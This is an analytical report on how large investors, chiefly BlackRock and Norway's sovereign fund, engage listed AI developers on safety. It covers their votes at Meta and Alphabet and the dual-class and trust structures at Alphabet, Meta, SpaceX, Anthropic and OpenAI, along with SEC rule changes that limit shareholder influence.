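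### Severe and long-run risks

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A common example is the ability to help someone make biological weapons. An investor could ask whether a company followed its framework before its latest release, and who outside the company checked. These questions do not require much technical knowledge, and stewardship teams already ask similar ones about climate targets.

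The coalition's four requests, SHARE's ten issues and BlackRock's five priorities do not include this question, and none of them refers to dangerous capabilities or loss of control. SHARE lists "control of technologies" among AI's effects on the wider economy but doesn't explain the phrase. The coalition's questions about red-teaming come closest, since testers could look for dangerous capabilities. But its members are mainly concerned with human rights, and the high-risk cases they have raised with software companies include harm to children and operations in conflict zones.

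The coalition's history probably explains some of this. It began as a campaign on digital inclusion and later absorbed another on facial recognition, so many of its members were already working on discrimination and surveillance. Investors who raise these harms can point to existing human rights standards, but they have no equally familiar standard for deciding whether a company has done enough to keep control of a future AI system.

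Some individual investors use broader language. Federated Hermes includes safety among its themes, particularly where "unintended consequences can be severe". L&G asks companies to identify high-risk systems, which could cover models with dangerous capabilities, and to explain how they reduce the risk. Railpen expects companies to follow "evolving industry good practice", which could include keeping to a safety framework. Norway's sovereign fund asks for additional controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks. A stewardship team could raise long-run safety under any of these policies. However, a company could answer most of these requests by describing how it tests its software for bias, and the investor would have no specific commitment to hold it to.

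### The case for restraint

BlackRock argues that boards and managers should run companies, that a minority shareholder should not tell them how to manage their risks, and that its clients want different things. When New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, criticised its voting record, BlackRock rejected the idea of judging stewardship against a single policy objective, according to Governance Intelligence's *Material focus*. BlackRock added a statement to its 2026 voting guidelines that it generally supports board and management recommendations. Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues describe the revised language as more neutral and designed to avoid any impression that BlackRock influences company decisions, in *BlackRock Investment Stewardship’s Updated Guidelines*.

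The trade body for British asset managers has called for realistic expectations of what stewardship can achieve and for less reliance on votes as the main way to judge it, IPE reported.

The argument for deferring to boards is convincing for technical decisions. A stewardship team should not tell Alphabet how to train a model. But the argument is a much weaker reason not to ask whether Alphabet has followed its own published policy, because the board would still set that policy.

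The argument about clients has some force too, since BlackRock lets many of them choose a different voting policy. By June 2026, clients holding $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion in eligible index fund assets had done so. BlackRock says the rest have entrusted it with their votes. Some surely have, but others may never have considered the choice.

BlackRock (2026) goes further in its stewardship report for the UK code, saying that it does not use stewardship to seek outcomes for "economies and societies as a whole", which it regards as the role of governments. It can still meet the code's principle on systemic risks, partly by taking part in industry discussions. But a manager with this view of its role is unlikely to press an AI developer about harm to people who are not its clients.

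### Are stewardship teams too small?

Critics such as Bebchuk and colleagues argue that restraint also suits managers, because they employ too few people to do much more. BlackRock's index stewardship team has grown from 24 people in 2016 to more than 60, and a separate team of 13 works with its active funds. In the year to June 2026, the index team voted on 154,110 proposals at 12,296 companies. If its 60 staff did nothing else, they would have a little over one working day a year for each company, up from less than half a day in 2016, and each person would handle about ten proposals every working day.

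Most of those votes are routine, and BlackRock concentrates its staff's time on a minority of companies. It spoke to 2,018 companies, about one in six of those where it voted, and to only 475 of them more than once. The 2,018 companies made up roughly 70% of the value of its clients' shares. By the same rough arithmetic, BlackRock could have given each of them about a week of one employee's time.

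The critics are right about the thousands of smaller companies in an index fund, but their argument is weaker for AI. Only a handful of listed companies develop the most advanced models, and they are among the largest holdings in almost any global fund. BlackRock could assign two people to each of them and still have most of its stewardship team left. For these companies, a manager's view of the purpose of stewardship matters more than the size of its team.

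AI may also reduce the work involved. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have announced that they will stop using proxy advisers and rely on their own AI systems for voting decisions, according to Majority Action. Such systems could read every company's disclosures and make it affordable for small funds to write their own voting policies. Majority Action warns that they may make mistakes, hide biases and leave nobody clearly accountable for a vote. It is particularly concerned that a system trained mainly on financial measures and past votes may handle risks to the whole economy badly. Such a system would also tend to repeat the votes managers already cast.

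## What has Norway's sovereign fund asked for on AI, and how has it voted?

Norway's sovereign fund has asked for company boards to be accountable for AI, for extra controls on the most dangerous systems, and for independent checks. These requests come closer to addressing long-run safety than those of most large investors, but the fund's follow-up has been modest. It has backed some AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet and opposed others, and its latest report on its meetings with companies has no category for AI. Since November 2025 it has also been unable to exclude more companies on ethical grounds.

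### The fund and how it votes

The Government Pension Fund Global invests Norway's oil and gas wealth abroad. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth more than 22 trillion kroner (over $2 trillion), according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026), an analysis for the broadcaster NRK. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, spread across more than 7,000 companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, an arm of the central bank, runs the fund under a mandate from the finance ministry to earn the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. The mandate also requires responsible investment, but only within that financial objective.

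The fund publishes how it will vote five days before each shareholder meeting, often with a short reason, so other investors have time to follow its lead. It does not coordinate its votes with other investors, and it says in a notice attached to the published votes that it does not intend to influence them. But Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance and compliance officer, wrote in the 2025 report that when the fund explains its reasoning, "others take notice". The fund is working with researchers in Lausanne to find out whether its early announcements change voting results.

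### The 2023 paper on responsible AI

Chief executive Nicolai Tangen and Smith Ihenacho set out the fund's view on AI in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. They expected AI to bring "severe and uncharted risks" as well as great opportunities, and placed a particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems.

| Subject | What the fund asks of companies | Bearing on long-run safety |
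|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | Weigh competitive deployment against risks to people and society, with enough expertise on the board | Strong, if the board is willing to delay a release |
| Explainability | Explain how they designed, trained and tested a system, and how it aligns with human values and intent | Strong for testing and alignment |
| Informing users | Tell people when they are dealing with AI and offer a remedy for harm | Weak |
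| Risk management | Assess a system's limits and what happens if it fails, and keep effective human control | Strong |
| Severe risks | Put additional controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks | Strongest, but the fund names no controls |
| Verification | Have outsiders verify systems and risk processes, with regular audits | Strong |
| Fairness | Prevent bias and take care over children and vulnerable people | Weak |
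| Regulation | Deal openly with regulators and standard setters | Indirect, since rules could bind every developer |

The request for explanations is easier to meet than L&G's, because it covers how a developer trained and tested a model rather than the model's inner processes. Alignment with "human values and intent" is harder to demonstrate. A developer can describe its methods and test results, but tests cannot yet show that a model will behave well in every situation.

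The one-sentence clause on severe risks is the most relevant to a developer losing control of an advanced system. The fund does not define a severe risk, so a company could claim to comply by pointing to its published safety framework. But together with the clause on verification, it gives the fund a sound basis for asking a developer to let outsiders test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, though Tangen and Smith Ihenacho did not ask for such tests.

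They wanted boards to have "expertise and resources" in proportion to the company's exposure, but did not ask companies to spend anything on safety research. A developer could satisfy every clause while investing little in long-run safety.

The fund managers' support for regulation may be more important, because a law would also reach developers with no outside shareholders. They argued that a diversified investor benefits from comprehensive rules, which can set safety standards and clarify who is liable for harm. They noted that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body, but stopped short of endorsing one. Their request that companies engage "constructively and transparently" with regulators also gives the fund grounds to question a developer that lobbies against safety laws.

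The fund does little to promote such laws itself. Norges Bank Investment Management hires no lobbyists, does not approach members of parliament or foreign governments, and stays out of coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers. It does answer public consultations, and responded to 34 in 2025. It says these covered corporate reporting, governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature disclosure, and does not mention AI.

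### What followed in meetings

The fund sent its paper to the boards of 60 large companies in its portfolio and has raised AI governance with technology companies. There is little sign that AI then became a major subject of its engagement.

In 2025 the fund held 3,198 meetings with companies and discussed governance or sustainability at 1,498 of them. It sorts these discussions into 21 topics, none of which is AI. Capital management came up at 863 meetings and climate change at 422. Data privacy, probably the closest topic to AI, came up at 16.

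These figures probably understate how much the fund discussed AI with companies. It may have recorded some of those conversations under human rights, board composition or one of the "other" categories, which include 150 meetings on social topics and 319 on governance. The 84 meetings on human rights involved companies that made up 19% of the value of the fund's shares, so some of the largest companies must have taken part, and most of those are technology companies. The companies in the data privacy meetings made up only 3%, which is too little to include more than one or two of the technology giants.

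The fund had the access to do more, as it held 193 board-level meetings in 2025 with 165 companies that made up 21% of its share portfolio. It also knows AI well as a user. In 2025 it began using large language models to screen every company on the day it enters the share portfolio, and it sold several holdings after finding possible links to problems such as fraud or forced labour. Its annual report has much more on these tools than on how companies should govern their own. The nearest it came to a public project on harm from technology was guidance it developed with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, on how companies should report their effects on children's rights online.

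### Votes at Meta

Shareholders put ten proposals on the ballot at Meta's 2026 annual meeting, and management opposed all of them. Norges Bank Investment Management supported five. The table shows its votes on the proposals closest to AI and on Meta's share structure.

| Proposal | Fund's vote | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report on risks of improperly using outside data to develop AI | Against | No significant gaps in how Meta manages or reports the risk |
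| Oversee and report on a data protection assessment of generative AI chatbots | For | Boards should account for material risks and disclose enough for investors |
| Report on how data centre expansion affects climate commitments | Against | No significant gaps |
| Report assessing human rights due diligence | For | Same as for chatbots |
| One vote per share | For | Votes should be in proportion to financial rights |

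The fund also backed proposals to report on antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms and to publish voting results separately for each class of shares. It opposed proposals to link executive pay to child safety, hold a vote on pay every year, and report on discrimination arising from the use of skilled-worker visas.

The first two votes in the table seem inconsistent, since the fund wanted more information about chatbots and personal data but not about the data Meta uses to build AI. The fund may have had good grounds for the distinction, but outsiders cannot tell, because its published reasons are standard passages from its voting guidelines. It gave exactly the same reason for its votes on chatbots, human rights and antisemitism. An engineer or director at Meta who wanted to satisfy the fund would not learn from that reason what the company had left out.

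One of those standard passages would make it hard for the fund to support a proposal on safety spending. The fund will not back a proposal that appears to "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods", or one that sets unrealistic targets or deadlines. Under this rule, it could support a request for Meta to publish its safety test results, but almost certainly not a request for Meta to devote a tenth of its research budget to long-run safety.

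The fund criticised Meta's disclosure, but it did not use the director elections to put pressure on the company over AI. It voted for 11 of the 12 candidates, including Mark Zuckerberg, and withheld its vote only from John Elkann, because of concerns about how much time he could give to the role.

### Alphabet's Proposal 11

In 2025 Google dropped a pledge from its AI principles not to pursue technologies whose main purpose was to cause harm, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It replaced the pledge with a more general promise to develop AI responsibly and within the law. Some shareholders thought this made government contracts riskier and filed a proposal for Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026.

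Proposal 11 was a request for a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's governance could let its products assist "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments, and on how to reduce that risk. It cited Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, as an example. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the campaign, wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its cloud and AI tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion supported the proposal and had written to Alphabet to request a meeting.

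The coalition's size was a little misleading, because its members directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of a company worth roughly $4.4 trillion. Norway's fund was a far bigger supporter. If its stake in Alphabet was close to its worldwide average of 1.5%, it was worth about $66 billion, 30 times the coalition's. Pinilla said the fund's support showed that the concern went beyond Zevin and "a handful of investors". The fund had decided separately, in keeping with its rule against coordinating votes.

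Supporters made a financial case as well as an ethical one. Kamil Zabielski of the Norwegian manager Storebrand told Nolan that weak safeguards could expose Alphabet to legal, regulatory and reputational costs. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim faith-based firm, worried that Alphabet would find it harder to recruit because many students had pledged not to work there.

Alphabet replied that it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework" for data privacy and security and that its disclosures were sufficient. This does not answer Pinilla's question, because a company can protect customers' data well without knowing what a government customer does with its tools. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, and the investment adviser JLens objected that the proposal singled out Israel. Their criticism of the example was reasonable, but the requested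 report would have covered any government, including the United States, whose defence department had recently signed a deal with Google.

The proposal received about 6% of the votes. Alphabet's founders control just over half and presumably opposed it, so about one in eight of the remaining votes were in favour, or slightly more if some outside shareholders did not vote. The fund may have persuaded a few others, but most large investors clearly did not follow it.

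Proposal 11 concerned misuse by customers, but the information it requested would also be useful for a different problem, a developer losing control of its own system. A company that cannot see what its AI is doing once a customer has deployed it would also be slow to notice a system behaving dangerously on its own.

### Where the fund holds back

Smith Ihenacho writes that the fund is a minority shareholder and does not "micromanage" boards or dictate operational decisions. This is close to BlackRock's position, although the fund is much more willing to vote for disclosure proposals. The fund's portfolio managers also help decide its most important votes. In 2025 they took part in voting decisions at 613 companies, which made up 64% of the value of the fund's shares.

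The fund supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024. Many investors were retreating from environmental and social issues at the time, but the drop does not prove that the fund had become less willing to oppose management. Smith Ihenacho noted that shareholder proposals in 2025 often pulled companies in opposing directions, and the total also depends on how many proposals other shareholders filed and how well they wrote them.

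The fund's dependence on technology shares gives it another reason for caution. Because it follows a broad index, the value of its stake in a company rises as the company grows. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, points out that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla now make up a large share of the world's share indices. On the estimate above, Alphabet alone makes up about 3% of the whole fund.

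The Norwegian government estimates on its website, Regjeringen.no, that transfers from the fund will pay for about 27% of the central government budget in 2026. A serious AI accident that brought down technology shares would therefore hurt public finances, which gives the fund a reason to press for safety. But delaying a product or spending heavily on safety could reduce profits in the short run, and the fund's managers would have to justify that under a mandate to maximise returns.

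### The suspension of ethical exclusions

Until November 2025, the fund could exclude companies, a stronger sanction than a vote. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and could recommend exclusion, and the central bank's executive board made the decision. In 2025, before the rules changed, the bank announced the exclusion of ten companies.

The fund excluded Caterpillar, the American construction machinery maker, and sold its stake because the Israeli military was using the company's machines. The decision drew a strong reaction in the United States. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the same reasoning could lead the Council to recommend selling shares in some of the world's largest companies, including a big American technology company. Tollersrud reports that Stoltenberg said this would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund.

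The government then appointed a committee to review the ethical rules and introduced temporary guidelines. The guidelines bar the central bank from excluding more companies or placing more under observation, but allow it to reverse earlier decisions. The Council on Ethics still monitors companies and can tell the bank where engagement might help.

The fund can still sell shares for financial reasons, and in 2025 it decided to sell or avoid 58 companies because of sustainability risks. But there are limits on how far its portfolio may depart from the index. It can drop a small steelmaker within those limits, but selling all of Alphabet or Microsoft would be a very large departure.

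Since 2006, exclusions have lowered the annual return on the fund's equity benchmark by only about 0.03 percentage points, mostly through missed gains from weapons manufacturers. Companies excluded for their conduct did worse than the rest of the market. This record is a limited guide to the cost of excluding a technology giant, which can alone account for several percent of the benchmark.

### What the ethics committee proposed

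The committee, chaired by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report on 15 October 2026. The Norwegian School of Economics, where one of the nine members is a professor, summarised it in *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee proposed that if the Council on Ethics finds a risk of serious ethical breaches, the central bank should generally try engagement first and exclude the company only if that fails. The Council would still assess companies, but the bank would decide what to do about them without the Council's recommendation.

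Tveitdal (2026) writes in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones. The committee reasoned that extensive exclusions could narrow the fund's choice of investments and reduce its long-term return. Its proposal to let the fund buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France attracted most of the public attention.

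Schjerva, who works for the consultancy Rud Pedersen, argues that two of the new considerations would shield large technology companies by making them "too big to exclude". The central bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad and diversified without a company, and whether the company's home country might retaliate. The first consideration favours very large companies, though the committee did not say how large a company must be for it to apply. The second favours companies from powerful countries.

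Under another proposal, selling a generic product would not normally be grounds for exclusion, even if the customer used it to commit serious abuses. A developer could argue that a general-purpose model or cloud service is such a product. If that argument were accepted, the government contracts behind Proposal 11 would be a matter for engagement and voting, and probably not for exclusion.

Schjerva is right about the direction of these changes, but they may make less practical difference than he suggests. Even under the old rules, the fund could not easily have excluded a company as large as Alphabet, and another investor would have bought the shares. The greater loss may be in transparency. The fund would still publish its exclusions and its reasons, but Tollersrud reports that the Council's advice to the bank would no longer become public. If the Council found a serious problem at an AI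 developer and the bank chose private engagement, outsiders might never hear of it.

The proposals are not yet policy. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would hold a consultation before proposing its own plan. His minority Labour government needs the Socialist Left and the Greens to pass its budget, and both parties attacked the report, mainly over nuclear weapons, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), from Norway's News in English. The Progress Party welcomed the proposal to give the central bank more freedom, and the Conservatives called the report a good starting point. The temporary guidelines are to remain in force until a new framework replaces them.

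## How much power do outside shareholders have over listed AI developers?

Outside shareholders cannot win a contested vote at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, even if they all vote the same way. They could win one at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, where each share carries one vote and nobody owns a majority. Outside shareholders also rely on a US rule that lets small investors put proposals on the ballot, and in September 2026 the regulator proposed to abolish it.

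| Company | Who decides a contested vote | Votes left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Class B holders, mainly the two founders | 41.1% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 39% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | No single holder | One vote per share |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 17.7% |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, through one special share (a separate trust elects most directors) | 49.9% |
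| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which appoints every director | None in director elections |

### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class B shares carry ten votes each, Class A one and Class C none. According to Alphabet's filings, Class B accounts for 6.9% of all shares and 58.9% of the votes. These figures imply that Class A makes up about 48% of the shares and the non-voting Class C about 45%. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B. Neither has a majority of the votes alone, so in principle outside shareholders could win by siding with one founder against the other. This isn't possible at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes.

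Shareholders at both companies regularly propose one vote per share. In 2026 the proposal received 31.2% at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta. If every Class B share at Alphabet voted against it, all the support came from Class A, and independent support was

31.2 / (100 − 58.9) = 76%

The same calculation for Meta gives 26.5 / 39, or 68%. The true figure for Alphabet would be lower if some Class B holders backed the proposal, and higher if some Class A holders did not vote. Either way, most outside shareholders who vote want to end the founders' extra votes, but the founders can keep refusing because even unanimous outside support would have produced only 41% of the vote at Alphabet and 39% at Meta.

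Investors agree far more about equal voting rights than about AI. Alphabet's Proposal 11, on government use of the company's technology, won only about one in eight of the independent votes. It would have failed even with one vote per share, so founder control is not the only obstacle.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

At these three companies, a majority of ordinary votes could unseat a director, so a campaign like Engine No. 1's at ExxonMobil would be possible. The largest index managers would probably decide the result, as they did at Exxon. But BlackRock, the largest of them, almost never backs social or environmental proposals. Microsoft's shareholders have enough votes to press the company on AI, but the largest have shown little interest in doing so.

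Investors who persuade Amazon's board to care more about long-run safety might also gain less influence over Anthropic than they expect. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. Nvidia and Microsoft also bought Class N shares in November 2026. Amazon therefore could not use general votes at Anthropic to promote safety, although it could still raise the subject as a business partner.

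### SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, and SpaceX (2026) later confirmed that they had. Press reports before the listing had put it at 79%. By a rough calculation from the filing, Musk owns a little under half of the shares, including options, but most of his are Class B shares with ten votes each.

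Musk could lose his majority of the overall vote and still control the board. Class B holders separately elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of nine. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists, and Musk owns most of Class B. Only Class B holders can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, so for now nobody can dismiss him without his consent. Levine and colleagues, the pension officials who wrote to SpaceX before the listing, called the plan even more restrictive than the arrangements at Meta and Alphabet. As a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, SpaceX may also operate without a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees. It intends to use some of these exemptions.

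Texas law lets a listed company restrict who can submit shareholder proposals, and SpaceX has done so. A shareholder or group must own 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price of $135, and must have held them for six months. It must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold a combined 17.7% of the votes, so a sponsor always has to solicit Musk. The pension systems that wrote to SpaceX manage just over $1 trillion, and they would have to invest about 5% of that in SpaceX to qualify as a group. The threshold does not apply to nominating directors, but Musk's votes would decide that election too.

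SpaceX set the same 3% threshold for derivative lawsuits. A federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company, though SpaceX acknowledges that further challenges are possible. A shareholder who met the threshold would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Showing that directors were careless in releasing a dangerous model would not be enough.

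A SpaceX shareholder must first go to the Texas Business Court, even with a claim under federal securities law. Arbitration, which the press had described as compulsory, follows only if another court makes a final decision not to transfer the case there. If a court also refuses to order arbitration, the case goes to a federal court in Houston. SpaceX admits that parts of this arrangement are legally untested. In every forum, its bylaws rule out a jury and prohibit class actions, which let many investors with small losses share the cost of a case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that SpaceX was the first major company to go public with an arbitration provision after the US regulator dropped its opposition to such provisions in September 2025.

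Levine and colleagues had asked for six changes on 13 May. They wanted one vote per share, or a seven-year limit on the extra votes, and they wanted shareholders to be able to remove Musk without his consent. They also asked for a mostly independent board with a separate chair, no compulsory arbitration, no 3% threshold for lawsuits, and a requirement that independent directors and outside shareholders approve large deals with Musk's other companies. Three weeks later SpaceX filed an amended prospectus that kept the extra votes, the rule against removing Musk without his consent, the arbitration clause and the 3% threshold, with Musk as both chairman and chief executive. On 9 June the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other asset owners, again argued for one share, one vote in a letter (CII, 2026). The offering went ahead, and the underwriters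 bought all the extra shares they were allowed to.

The officials had little to bargain with, since their index holdings would probably come to include SpaceX anyway.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, completed its listing on 20 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion. Class A shares have one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote.

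Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a single Class F share carries the other 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders own it through a company they set up for the purpose. The share has no claim on profits, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Those shares raise their combined vote somewhat above 50.1%. On Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would not weaken their hold on Class F.

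The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns another special share, Class T, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The founders control the general vote, which elects the other three, so ordinary shareholders cannot elect anyone by themselves. They had more say before the listing, when holders of voting preferred shares chose one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

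Anthropic tells buyers that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". But if no majority of founders agrees on how to vote Class F, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, that can happen only if a founder abstains or has left. Class F also disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four.

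Ordinary shareholders may have more power in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if they hold $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation. That is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, and far below SpaceX's threshold of $53 billion. Winning would be hard because the law protects informed and disinterested decisions unless no person of sound judgement would approve them.

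It is less clear who can overrule the trust. In 2023, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described as a failsafe to protect stockholders' interests. Shortly before the listing, Loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, insiders now have a power over the trust that outside shareholders lack.

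Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports his view. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. At the time of the listing, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

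Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that decisions it makes for safety may hurt the share price. The warning makes it harder for a shareholder to claim later that the company hid this risk, but it does not commit Anthropic to making such decisions. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that Anthropic would take some measures only if the whole industry did.

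### OpenAI

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing but that the listing might take some time, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, most people can invest in it only indirectly, for example through shares in SoftBank or Microsoft.

OpenAI's investors do not elect its board. When the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. A listing would not necessarily change this, as Anthropic's listing shows.

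A critic of such arrangements told Fortune that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained now than they were in 2023. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him soon left the board. Although the board had full legal control, it gave way to employees and investors who had no votes. The Foundation's veto may therefore be hard to use against a popular chief executive, even though it is a stronger formal power than shareholders have at the other developers.

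### Does insulation protect safety work?

Anthropic prepared to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Whether this is good for safety depends partly on what those shareholders would have asked for.

Suppose Anthropic finds worrying results in a finished model's safety tests and delays the release for three months. At a company with one vote per share, an activist fund could campaign to replace the directors over the lost revenue, and managers who feared such a campaign might release the model early. That campaign could not succeed at Anthropic. But if Anthropic released the model despite the tests, a pension fund that considered this reckless could not replace the directors either.

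When it introduced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. AI could do huge harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over it. Anthropic wanted trustees who could make sure its leaders examined future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed first.

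This is a good argument for giving power to people with no money at stake, but a weaker one for Class F, because each founder owned about $20 billion of Class A shares at the offer price. Their pledges to give most of it away reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, no independent trust appoints directors, so the protection depends on the founders' judgement. Founder control did not prevent Google from dropping its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

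Controlling the votes also does little to relieve commercial pressure. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September 2026, according to Zinner. Some suppliers have financing agreements that pay out only when Anthropic meets certain conditions. There is no evidence that the suppliers have used these agreements to influence safety decisions, but a company with commitments this large has a strong reason not to delay a product for long.

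Insulation therefore protects safety work from shareholders who oppose it, but not from the need for revenue, and it takes away the votes of shareholders who want more caution. Its value depends on how many shareholders are in each group. Anthropic's trust gives some reason to think that insulation could favour safety there, but SpaceX's structure gives no similar reason because it protects whatever Musk decides.

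### When engagement counts as seeking control

US disclosure rules limit even investors with enough votes to influence a company. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a listed company must disclose the stake. An investor that does not seek to influence control can usually file a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file Schedule 13D, which requires it to describe its plans for the company and promptly update the filing if they change. BlackRock and Vanguard own more than 5% of many companies, so they depend on the short form.

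In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, took a stricter view of who may use the short form for disclosing large shareholdings. An investor using the form can still tell a company its views and how they affect its votes. But it may lose the right to use the form if it pressures management, for example by suggesting that it will oppose directors unless the company makes a particular change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

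Under this guidance, BlackRock could tell Microsoft's board that AI developers ought to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities. But it would take a legal risk if it added that it would vote against the chair unless Microsoft published its tests within a year. That threat is the part most likely to change a reluctant board's mind. The guidance does not affect Norway's sovereign fund in the same way, because the fund typically owns about 1.5% of a company. But if several investors form a group, the law adds their stakes together, which discourages the largest managers from joining a coordinated campaign.

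### The shareholder proposal rule

Most shareholder proposals reach the ballot through the SEC's Rule 14a-8. A shareholder can submit a proposal after holding at least $25,000 of the company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The company may leave the proposal off the ballot only if one of the rule's exceptions applies, such as the one for ordinary business matters.

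For decades, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. Their view did not bind a court, but it usually settled the matter. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving substantive views on these requests until the end of September 2026, except on whether a proposal was improper under state law. Companies still had to notify the SEC, but they could decide for themselves whether they had legal grounds to exclude a proposal. A shareholder who disagreed had to persuade the company or sue, and suing makes little sense for someone with a few thousand dollars of shares and a non-binding request.

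Despite this, the largest AI developers had AI proposals on their ballots in 2026, with at least ten across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. A company of that size may prefer defeating a proposal in a vote it cannot lose to defending an exclusion in court.

On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues that Congress never gave it the authority to make such a rule. According to its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the rule has also departed from its original purpose and draws the SEC into judgements about state law. The public had 60 days from official publication to comment, so the comment period could not close before mid-November. The existing rule stays in force until the SEC adopts a final version of the proposal.

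State law and each company's own documents would then decide whether a proposal gets onto the ballot. The SEC believes the federal rule has held back such arrangements. But Texas wrote its law while the federal rule was in force, and SpaceX used that law to set a $53 billion threshold. Other states and companies might set more generous terms, but a board that dislikes shareholder proposals would have little reason to.

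The plan also covers proposals that a shareholder raises at the meeting without getting them into the company's materials. Most investors vote in advance by proxy, which means authorising someone, usually the company's managers, to cast their votes. Managers are sometimes barred from using those proxies to vote on such a proposal, so companies often feel obliged to put it on the voting card. The SEC would let managers vote the proxies as they see fit in more cases, unless a shareholder has opted out. Managers could then use other investors' proxies to defeat a popular proposal raised at the meeting.

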